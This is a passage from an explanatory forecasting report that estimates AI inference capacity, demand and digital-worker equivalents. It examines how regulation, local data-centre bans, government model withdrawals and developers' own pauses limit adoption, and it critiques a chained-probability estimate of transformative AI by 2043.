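| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Going from the shortest prompts to the longest reduces output 40-fold, but total tokens read and written fall less than threefold. Most of the output is therefore lost because the model reads more text for each answer. This matters for AI agents, which may read a lot of code before changing a few lines. The lowest output figure may be too pessimistic for agents, because the calculation treats each request separately, whereas agents can often reuse the cache from an earlier step.

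Two other simplifications roughly cancel out. The calculation leaves out the other 60% of the world's computing capacity, and including it would multiply the results by about 2.5 if those chips are equally good at inference. The calculation also assumes that every chip serves users, but Epoch AI found that OpenAI used only about half of its compute for inference in 2025. If other owners did the same, correcting both simplifications would raise the results by about a quarter.

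### When demand could overtake supply

Epoch AI estimated that this capacity, measured by the combined arithmetic speed of all the chips, was growing 3.4-fold a year, while memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold. In November 2026, using a newer index that also accounts for communication between chips, it found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Forecasts based only on arithmetic speed may therefore underestimate how fast supply for agents is growing.

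Demand is harder to measure. Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the research firm Exponential View estimated the world total at about 5 billion. Both figures probably include input tokens, and both had been growing about tenfold a year. If eight-ninths of the world total was input, output was about 0.6 billion tokens per second, far below what the chips could produce with short prompts.

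Epoch AI also asked what would happen if all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at the biggest technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million engineers using AI at these rates would need 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens per second. With the longest prompts, the chips could produce only 0.5 billion per second. But these are estimates of potential demand, and the upper one assumes that every engineer would spend the full $300 a day.

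If supply starts at *S* and grows by a factor of *g* a year, while demand starts at *D* and grows by a factor of *h*, demand catches up after:

> ln(*S*/*D*) / ln(*h*/*g*) years

| Supply divided by demand at the start | Yearly growth of supply | Yearly growth of demand | Years until they are equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.4-fold | 10-fold | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.4-fold | 10-fold | 2.8 |
| 5 | 4.6-fold | 10-fold | 2.1 |
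| 5 | 3.4-fold | 5-fold | 4.2 |

With supply at five times demand, a shortage is about a year and a half away. Quadrupling the initial surplus delays it by 1.3 years, while halving the growth factor for demand delays it by 2.7 years. The growth rates therefore matter more to a forecast than the exact size of today's surplus. Once demand catches up with supply, use can grow only as fast as supply. Prices rise or companies ration access, as some did in 2026, and some customers switch to smaller models.

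The most important caveat is that Epoch AI's supply estimate holds model size fixed. If a model half the size could do the same work a year later, the same chips could do roughly twice as much of it, so supply for that work would grow nearly sevenfold a year instead of 3.4-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better models and software cut the cost of answering science questions about 3.2-fold a year. Combining that with 3.4-fold growth in hardware capacity gives almost 11-fold annual growth in supply, enough to keep up with the demand proxies.

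This comparison is rough because the proxies count tokens from models of all sizes, and cheaper answers also encourage people to ask for more. But it suggests that a shortage would mainly affect people who want the largest models, while people satisfied with models as capable as last year's could still get plenty of tokens. Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than the best models of its time, and the chips would produce fewer tokens from a larger model.

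### Converting tokens into digital workers

Forecasters measure how much work AI could do in digital workers, because token counts don't show this. One digital worker is the AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could run.

It first estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for roughly 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used message counts. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each come to 16 trillion tokens, and business customers' software might add another 4 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens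 a day.

Epoch AI then estimated the number of tokens in a person's working day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by this gives about 80 million digital workers. But a token from GPT-5 may achieve less than a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that took a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

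Combining these conversions produced a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. The estimate also became outdated quickly. If OpenAI was using about 850,000 H100-equivalents for inference by the end of 2025, the same ratio would give about 12 million digital workers.

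An older method divides the available computing by what a human brain is thought to use. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain would perform nearly 10²⁰ a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ a day would support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times lower than its own estimate, but the published figures give a gap of about 70 times.

The brain-based figure is so low because it assumes AI needs as much computing as a brain to do the same work. A person who thinks 240,000 tokens in eight hours produces about eight per second, or one token for roughly every 120 trillion brain operations. That is 200 to 1,200 times as many operations per token as GPT-5 needed. GPT-5 used about 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person on METR's tasks, but this offsets only part of the difference. The method also assumes the brain works day and night, and counting only eight hours would triple the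 result. The brain's computing power is very uncertain. Some models, such as the economic model GATE, let the amount of computing needed vary from task to task.

The number of digital workers that a given supply of chips can run also depends on how fast each one works. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the specialised inference chips expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The faster option would produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total. It would suit urgent research in which each step depends on the last, while the slower one could answer far more customers. Forecasts of how many people AI can serve therefore depend on which speed companies choose to sell.

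### Checking the estimates against electricity

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, start from electricity instead of chips. They take the upper end of a projection that AI in the United States will use 165 to 326 terawatt-hours in 2028, and assume 0.0005 watt-hours per token:

> 326 trillion watt-hours / 0.0005 watt-hours per token ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year

This is about 1,800 trillion tokens a day, or 225,000 for each of the world's 8 billion people, which happens to be close to Epoch AI's figure for a day of human thought. But if AI needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, 225,000 tokens would be enough for only 3% to 28% of a person's working day.

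Litowitz and colleagues' assumption of 0.0005 watt-hours per token is consistent with Epoch AI's work on chips. Dean puts the peak power of a data centre at about 1,700 watts for each chip of this generation, so 3.4 million of them would draw about 5.8 gigawatts. Dividing that by Epoch AI's output estimates gives about 0.00008 watt-hours per output token with the shortest prompts, 0.0003 with medium ones and 0.003 with the longest. If everyone used AI with very long prompts, the same electricity would provide only about 35,000 output tokens per person per day.

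The three calculations give very different daily totals because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Tokens per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's output in 2025 | What one company probably generated | 19 trillion |
| Epoch AI, GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 | What existing chips could generate with one model | 43 to 1,700 trillion |
| Litowitz and colleagues, US electricity in 2028 | What a projected electricity supply could power | 1,800 trillion |

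The electricity budget leaves out training, which Litowitz and colleagues say takes 30% to 40% of AI's electricity, so the estimate is too high in that respect. It also assumes no improvement in efficiency after 2024, which makes the estimate too low. Data centres outside the United States would add to the total. The budget does not account for whether there will be enough chips to use the electricity.

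Litowitz and colleagues also argue that hardware, not energy, was the binding limit in 2024. They estimate that people received about 125 tokens each per day, while the electricity AI used could have produced 44,500. This comparison doesn't support their conclusion, because the 44,500 figure is based on electricity that AI hardware in the United States had already used, so that hardware must have existed. Training, other kinds of AI, less efficient models or an underestimate of the tokens could all help explain the gap. A better way to tell whether chips or electricity was the limit would be to check whether data centres had power but no chips to install, or finished chips were waiting for a power connection.

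## Representing laws, permits and developers' own restrictions

A company can have chips, electricity and willing customers and still lack permission to serve them. The schematic represents the law as a single number, *L*, the most users it permits. Few laws state such a number, so a forecaster has to decide how to represent each rule. The best choice may be a probability of prohibition, a delay, an added cost, a cap on quantity, or a restriction to certain uses or places.

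### Five ways to represent a rule

A probability of prohibition suits a yes-or-no decision, such as a court case or a referendum. A delay suits a review that nearly every applicant eventually passes. If companies can satisfy a rule by spending money, such as the one requiring a nurse at dialysis sessions, the forecaster should add that expense to the price. A cap suits quotas and other fixed totals. A restriction suits rules that allow a technology only for some purposes or in some places, such as the US sonic boom ban, which limited supersonic airliners to routes over water.

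Rules of all five kinds can have the same effect at first and very different effects later. Suppose a medical device would have 100,000 users in year 1 without any rules, then 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000, and 1 million from year 5 onwards. Each rule in this table halves expected use in year 4:

| Rule | Users in year 4 | Users in year 6 | What would raise use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance of a permanent ban | 0 or 800,000 | 0 or 1 million | Winning the decision |
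| One-year delay | 400,000 | 1 million | Waiting |
| Added cost that halves demand | 400,000 | 500,000 | A cheaper device |
| Cap of 400,000 users | 400,000 | 400,000 | A larger quota |
| Approval for half of patients only | 400,000 | 500,000 | Approval for the others |

A forecaster who mistakes the added cost for a delay will predict 1 million users in year 6, twice the real number. A forecaster who mistakes it for a cap will miss the growth that follows when the device gets cheaper. When a ban is possible, the usual error is to average the outcomes with and without it. The average, 400,000 users in year 4, can't happen, and a factory built for that many would be useless if the ban takes effect and half the size needed if it doesn't.

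Uncertainty about future rules can also raise costs. *Timing Is Everything*, a 2014 paper by Kobos, Malczynski and colleagues at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, cites an estimate that doubt about future climate policy could add 5% to 35% or more to the price of electricity from coal and gas, because investors want to be paid for the risk. The paper also mentions California's wind industry, where companies rushed to build turbines before tax credits expired and often built poor ones.

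### Regulatory readiness levels

The Sandia researchers wanted energy models to include the time that approval takes. They extended NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system that works in service, with five levels of regulatory readiness and five of market readiness. A technology moves up the regulatory levels as its supporters gain access to the regulatory process, secure political support, get effective policy, show that the technology does no harm and make it politically acceptable.

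Kobos, Walker and Malczynski (2013), in an earlier report also called *Timing is Everything*, turned this into a simulation. Political support accumulates each year in invented "traction units", and the technology moves up a level when the total reaches a threshold that the user has chosen. Support can also decay as the public loses interest. The researchers ran the simulation for a hypothetical technology:

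| Run | Technology | Regulation | Market | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | 9.5 years | 7 years | 5.5 years | 22 years |
| Triple the research funding | 3.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 16 |
| Triple the public support | 9.5 | 2.25 | 5.5 | 17.25 |
| Triple the yearly demand | 9.5 | 7 | 2 | 18.5 |

In another run, support accumulated at the base rate, but supporters gave up if progress fell too far below what they expected. The technology stopped at the second regulatory level and never got to market. Slow approval can therefore lead to permanent failure, and a forecaster who represents regulation only as a delay will miss this.

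The simulation mostly divides the support required by the support gained each year, so tripling yearly support cuts the regulatory stage to about a third. Both inputs are assumptions, so these numbers are not evidence about how long real approvals take. Kobos and colleagues say results can be very specific to the case. The method is more useful as a checklist of barriers that a measure of technical readiness leaves out. The Department of Energy's *Adoption Readiness Levels* similarly include regulatory risk among those barriers.

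The base case also assumes that regulators start work only when the technology is finished. If they started at the same time as the engineers, their 7 years would fit inside the 9.5 years of development, and the total would drop from 22 years to 15. That saves more time than tripling public support does, and extra support would then save no further time. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, US air pollution rules developed largely in parallel with scrubbers, which remove sulphur from power station smoke, so power companies had a reason to buy the equipment at about the time it was ready.

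The level also varies by place. New York banned hydraulic fracturing for shale gas while neighbouring Pennsylvania allowed it, so a single national level would have described neither state.

### Nuclear power

Regulation added time and cost to American nuclear power, and people still dispute how much of the industry's decline it explains. In a 1962 report to President Kennedy, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expected nuclear power to reach about 40 gigawatts of capacity by 1980 and to supply half of the country's electricity by 2000. The 1980 figure was slightly too low. Utilities then ordered reactors in large numbers, and by the early 1970s the AEC expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000, or roughly 1,000 gigawatts. In 2000, the country had 104 reactors with a capacity of about 97 gigawatts.

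The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that regulators kept tightening safety rules while nuclear plants were under construction, which quadrupled the cost of a plant even after adjusting for inflation. Between the early and late 1970s, the steel needed for a plant of the same output rose by 41% and the piping by 50%, and construction time grew from about 7 years to 12.

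The extra years alone add to the cost because interest builds up before the plant earns anything. If a utility spends $4 billion evenly over the construction period and borrows at 10%, it owes about $5.8 billion at completion if construction takes 7 years and about $7.7 billion if it takes 12.

Other research has found a smaller role for regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, broke down the rise in US costs between 1976 and 1987. More than half of it came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. But some of the extra supervision and engineering was there to satisfy regulators, so soft costs can't be fully separated from the costs of regulation.

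International comparisons haven't settled the argument either. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs fell in South Korea, which suggests that the American increase was avoidable. Koomey and two colleagues replied that nobody had independently checked the Korean figures and that the study left out interest.

Slower growth in electricity demand is the other main explanation. Americans' electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but it grew by less than 3% a year between 1973 and 2000. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and cancelled coal plants too. Orders collapsed several years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have started the decline, although it led to stricter rules for plants still under construction.

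Running 70% of the time, the forecast 1,000 gigawatts of reactors would have produced about 6,100 terawatt-hours a year. The whole country generated only about 3,800 in 2000. If nuclear power had won the half of the market that the AEC once expected, it would have produced 1,900 terawatt-hours. It actually produced about 750. On this rough calculation, weak demand reduced nuclear output by a factor of about 3.2, and nuclear power's smaller share of the market reduced it by a further factor of 2.5.

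The AEC's forecast would thus have failed badly under any safety rules. Regulation probably explains much of why nuclear power ended up with a fifth of the market instead of half, along with poor project management and cheap coal. The causes also reinforced one another. Utilities that no longer needed the electricity slowed construction, which added interest and left more plants unfinished when new safety rules took effect.

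A forecaster in 1972 who treated regulation as a five-year delay would have corrected very little of the error. If the AEC expected nuclear capacity to grow by 8% a year in the late 1990s, the delay would have lowered its figure for 2000 from 1,000 gigawatts to about 680. The extra time made plants more expensive, and utilities responded by cancelling many that the forecaster would have counted as merely late.

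### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how a technology can reach the public in a restricted version. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that the following year Tesla would have more than a million cars able to work as robotaxis, which owners would use themselves and rent out when they didn't need them. Instead, the driverless cars that reached passengers belonged to fleets and stayed within set areas. In February 2026 Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest US service, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, which is far less than a thousandth of American car trips.

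Some companies predicted that self-driving cars would operate in fleets, but their dates were still wrong. John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years.

In California, a company needs one permit to operate driverless cars and another to charge passengers, and the first specifies the roads and conditions in which the cars may drive. Regulators can also withdraw permission from a single company. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service the next year, while Waymo kept expanding. A forecast for the industry would have needed to include a small chance that each company would be barred from operating, as well as a list of approved places.

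Companies kept self-driving cars inside limited service areas even where the law did not require it. Arizona and Texas allowed driverless cars statewide with few conditions, but companies there still started in parts of Phoenix and Austin because they had to map the streets, test the cars in local conditions, and provide depots and remote staff. The main limit on private cars that drive themselves anywhere was therefore what the technology could do safely at an acceptable cost. Legal permission in every state would have changed the forecast for fleets somewhat and the forecast for private cars very little.

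### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health may write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

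The list of treatments restricts use, while supervision adds a cost that falls over time. If a review takes four minutes and a doctor spends six hours a day on reviews, checking every prescription limits that doctor to 90 patients a day, but checking 5% would allow 1,800. Most of the saving that makes an AI prescriber attractive therefore appears in the last stage.

Supervision loosens in stages that depend on the number of patients, so the timing depends on demand. A service that attracts 10 patients a week needs almost a year to reach its 500th, while one that attracts 100 a week needs five weeks. A forecast with a single approval date for "AI prescribing in Utah" would leave out this dependence on demand and how narrow the permission is. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Renewals could easily reach more people than new acne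 prescriptions, though they require less medical judgement.

### Votes against data centres

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters were worried about electricity costs and local control.

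The 40 results include 27 approved measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them. Five of these were full bans and twelve were partial bans. The count also includes zoning referendums and advisory questions, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). An advisory vote does not block a data centre by itself, although it shows councillors what their voters want.

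Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). At the 1,700 watts per chip that Dean assumes for a recent data centre, 25 megawatts would run about 15,000 chips, which is enough for a local computing centre but less than half a percent of the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025. The rule therefore excludes the huge sites that AI companies want but allows smaller ones.

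To estimate the national effect, a forecaster needs to know how much capacity companies planned in these places and how much of it can move:

> capacity lost by a given date = capacity planned in restricted places × share that can't move in time

If companies plan 60 gigawatts nationally, 3 of them in towns that vote for bans, and 2 of those 3 can move elsewhere in time, the country loses 1 gigawatt, or less than 2% of the total. The real figures are unknown, but the United States has nearly 39,000 counties, towns and cities, and only 17 of the November measures were full or partial bans. These votes alone probably reduce national capacity very little. Counting towns could understate the loss if the bans cover unusually good sites, since few places have both enough land and a strong grid connection.

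Moving also takes time, because a builder that has waited three years for a grid connection may have to join another queue, though many apply in several places at once to avoid this. Local moratoria, which stop new approvals for a fixed period, usually cause delays too. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, found that local opposition blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion in the two years to March 2025. Sites that already have permission can generally go ahead, so a ban passed in late 2026 should affect capacity in 2029 more than in 2027.

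A statewide rule would be much more serious than a local one because builders could no longer move to the next town. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Ohio already has more than 200. The local votes therefore matter more as evidence about future state laws than for the capacity they block. If several large states acted together, more capacity would be restricted and a smaller share of projects could move.

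A July 2025 executive order was meant to speed up federal reviews for large data centres and the power equipment they need. Faster reviews can shorten the wait for a project that crosses federal land or needs a federal permit, but they don't lift a town's ban on data centres. A forecaster should count the time saved only for projects that a federal review was delaying.

### Government limits on AI models

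Governments can also restrict the models themselves. A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. As written, this would delay a release briefly at most, and might not delay it at all if officials test the model while the company is doing its own testing.

A forecaster shouldn't rely on the text of the order alone. By its own terms, the order creates no licensing requirement, but events that month showed that the government had another power that could take a model off the market immediately. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July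 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, puts the withdrawal at twenty days, about 5% of a year. Total AI use would have fallen by much less than 5% that year, because customers could switch to Anthropic's other models or to competitors. The interruption was much more serious for a company that had built its product around one of the withdrawn models. A forecast for a particular model therefore needs a probability of sudden withdrawal and a range for its duration, while a forecast for AI as a whole can mostly ignore a single withdrawal this short.

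Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, 3% of worldwide turnover equals 15% of a year's EU revenue. Most companies would probably pay that to stay in such a large market, so the fine is best represented as an added cost. The power to restrict access should be represented as a probability of prohibition that applies only in the EU. A company may also release a model there later or with fewer features, which would affect hardly anyone outside the EU.

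### Developers' own pauses

AI companies have begun to restrict themselves as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

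The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", estimated how much these steps would slow AI down. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

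| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| The same | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
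| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay postpones the milestone by only about 5% to 7% of that time, mainly because other research and development continues. Researchers can still improve existing models with further training, write better tools and run experiments, perhaps on chips that the pretraining run would have used. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note a related weakness in a proposed limit on pretraining progress, which would not account for advances made outside pretraining.

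A later run can also catch up. Suppose a training run takes 12 weeks and better methods cut the computing it needs to a third each year. A run that starts six weeks later would then take about 10.6 weeks and finish only 4.6 weeks late. And if something else was going to hold up the result anyway, even less of the delay matters:

> delay to the result = delay to one step − spare time in that step, or zero if the spare time is longer

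If a model would have been ready on March 1 but the chips to serve it arrive on April 1, a six-week delay in training postpones its release by less than two weeks, because the release had to wait for the chips anyway. For the same reason, regulators in the Sandia example added no delay when they worked alongside the engineers.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. Each model is late to start helping build its successor, so the delays add up and the total can exceed a single waiting period. The total doesn't grow further because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

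All of these estimates come from one group's model of how AI speeds up AI research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The figures are medians of wide ranges, and the calculations for full automation generously assume that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The estimate of 2 to 3 days could be badly wrong if pretraining is the main limit on progress. The conclusion that the resulting delay is far shorter than six weeks is more secure than the exact number, because it depends only on other research remaining useful.

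Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the small estimate, because a six-week delay can make a company lose its lead but barely affect when somebody reaches a given capability. The critics object that the steps are too small for their purpose. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short, and Gould and Bostock argue that the proposals would not provide the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

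Restrictions on releasing AI models usually affect the number of users sooner than restrictions on training them. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so users waited only about a month longer for a new model. A forecaster who treated the cancellation as a prohibition would have correctly predicted that GPT-6.1 Astra would stay unreleased, but would have missed how soon users would get its successor. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause has no end date, so a forecast of who will use Anthropic's next model needs a range of possible release dates and some probability that the public gets only a restricted version.

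## Combining limits by multiplying conditional probabilities

A forecaster who has estimated cost, supply and law separately still has to turn them into one forecast. If a technology needs several things to happen, the forecaster can multiply their probabilities, provided that each one assumes the earlier things have happened. For three events:

> P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

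Multiplying conditional probabilities to combine limits applies the chain rule of probability. The fullest AI example is a 2023 paper that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AI by 2043, while the contest's judges put the chance at roughly 10% to 45%.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

The question was whether, by 2043, AI would be in use at scale and able to do nearly all valuable human work for at most $25 an hour. That price had to cover the cost of running the AI, a share of its training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. In the table, a "decisive" delay is one long enough to push this past 2043.

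| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms that can do the work | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No decisive delay from regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No decisive delay because early AI advises or causes one | 90% | 0.67% |
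| No decisive delay from war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No decisive delay from pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No decisive delay from a depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The steps for cost, chips and power, and regulation together multiply the probability by 0.16 × 0.46 × 0.70, or about 0.05, which cuts the forecast by a factor of almost 20. Without them, the other seven steps give about 7.8%, which is already below the judges' range. Giving each of the three steps a probability of 80% would make the forecast about 4%.

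### How a brain estimate became 16%

The cost figure starts from an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. Earlier researchers estimated about 10¹⁵ operations a second, by counting one operation each time one of the brain's 10¹⁵ or so synapses (the connections between neurons) fires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this far too low. They multiplied it by about 1,000, because a 2021 study needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one real neuron, and by about another 100, because a neuron can fire 100 times a second and has to keep computing whether to do so. This gave them 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second.

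They assumed that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. Matching a brain would then take between 100,000 and 1 million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, at least 10,000 times too much.

Better hardware could close only part of this gap. Computing per dollar had been improving by about 27% a year. The paper extends that trend for 15 years, which gives a gain of about 38 times and leaves five years to manufacture the chips. It assigns a 50% chance to a tenfold improvement, 40% to a hundredfold one, 8% to anything better and 2% to no improvement. The rest of the saving had to come from AI that needs much less computing than a brain. The paper treats this requirement as very uncertain and spreads its probability evenly over ten levels, from 10¹⁶ operations a second or less to 10²⁵ or more. The combinations of hardware improvement and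 computing requirement that cost less than $25 an hour have a total probability of about 16%.

The 16% estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Some combinations cost exactly $25, such as AI that needs 10¹⁷ operations a second on hardware ten times better, and the paper counted these as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the estimate to about 26%, as would starting from a brain estimate ten times lower. Critics thought the brain estimate was too high by much more than a factor of ten, since computers already matched people on some visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing it implied. Sanders replied that he could easily accept a brain estimate 10 to 100 times lower, and that this would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability for this step.

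### The figures for chips, power and regulation

The estimate for chips and power uses seven possible levels of need, each given an equal chance of being the right one. For each level, it includes a guess at how likely the world was to reach that level in time for AI to do about a tenth of all human work.

| Silicon wafers needed | Power needed | Chance of getting both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 GW | 98% |
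| 100,000 | 1 GW | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 GW | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 GW | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 GW | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 GW | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 GW | Under 1% |

The average estimated probability of success is 46%. Most of the uncertainty is about how much computing AI will need. For a given amount, the estimated probability is close to 100% if the amount is low and close to zero if it is high.

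Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call their 70% for regulation a guess and give no calculation for it. They support it with cases in which governments or public opinion held back a working technology, such as nuclear power and human cloning. They expected governments to act once cheap thinking machines threatened people's jobs. Their single probability covers prohibition or long delay, but not rules that would only add cost or restrict AI to certain uses.

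### Whether the figures are truly conditional

The chain rule is exact however strongly the steps are correlated, as long as each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding. The common objection that correlated steps shouldn't be multiplied is therefore wrong as stated.

Suppose AI is equally likely to need a little computing or a lot. If it needs a little, the cost step and the chip step each have a 90% chance of success, and if it needs a lot, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each step has a 50% chance. If AI turns out to be cheap, it probably needs little computing, so the chance of making enough chips rises to 82%. The chance that both steps succeed is therefore 50% × 82%, or 41%, rather than the 25% found by multiplying the two 50% chances.

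Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of this danger. They cite the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by treating it as six stages, each with even odds. A candidate who had already won five stages would have been a strong favourite in the sixth. They say they avoided this mistake and that their 46% assumes factories and power plants being built much faster than they would otherwise expect. The objection therefore succeeds only if some of their figures are still too close to unconditional probabilities.

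The 46% estimate for chip production probably counts the cost limit twice. In the paper's suggested split of the $25 hourly cost, running the AI, training it and its robot body might each take about $8. That leaves about $16 an hour for computing, enough to rent 6.4 chips at $2.50 each. The paper assumes about 250 million AI workers, who would need at most 1.6 billion chips, or 32 million wafers at 50 chips per wafer. Better chips don't change this maximum, because it depends only on the price of a chip. AI that needed 100 million wafers would already have failed the cost step, unless wafers had become much cheaper. Yet the top three levels in the table, which hold 43% of the probability, all assume at least 100 million wafers. Averaging only the other four levels raises the estimate from 46% to 79%.

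The depression figure has a similar weakness. It is based on a historical rate of about one severe depression in 200 years, but a world close to automating most work would probably be in an investment boom. Such a boom could also end in a crash, so it is less clear whether the figure is too high or too low.

Correcting the chip figure alone raises the combined probability from 0.4% to 0.7%, so a forecaster who accepts the other nine steps should still accept the paper's headline estimate of less than 1%.

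### Missing routes and unnecessary steps

Multiplication also gives too low a figure if there is another way to reach the result. The paper has separate steps for events that could slow AI down, such as wars and depressions, but none for events that could speed it up, such as an international race or a breakthrough by an expensive early AI. Suppose such events have a 3% chance of producing transformative AI by 2043 when the ten steps would not. Because the original figure is so small, including them would raise the total to about 3.4%, more than eight times as high.

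The authors reply that their steps are too general to exclude many routes. They don't assume any particular algorithm, and their only firm technical assumption is that the AI will run on silicon transistors. They also doubt that early AI would speed things up much, because steam engines, electricity and computers all helped produce more of themselves without causing a sudden jump in growth. These are reasonable answers about technology, but they don't explain why only harmful surprises get their own steps. Sanders later agreed that adding steps for helpful surprises would be reasonable and would give much higher probabilities.

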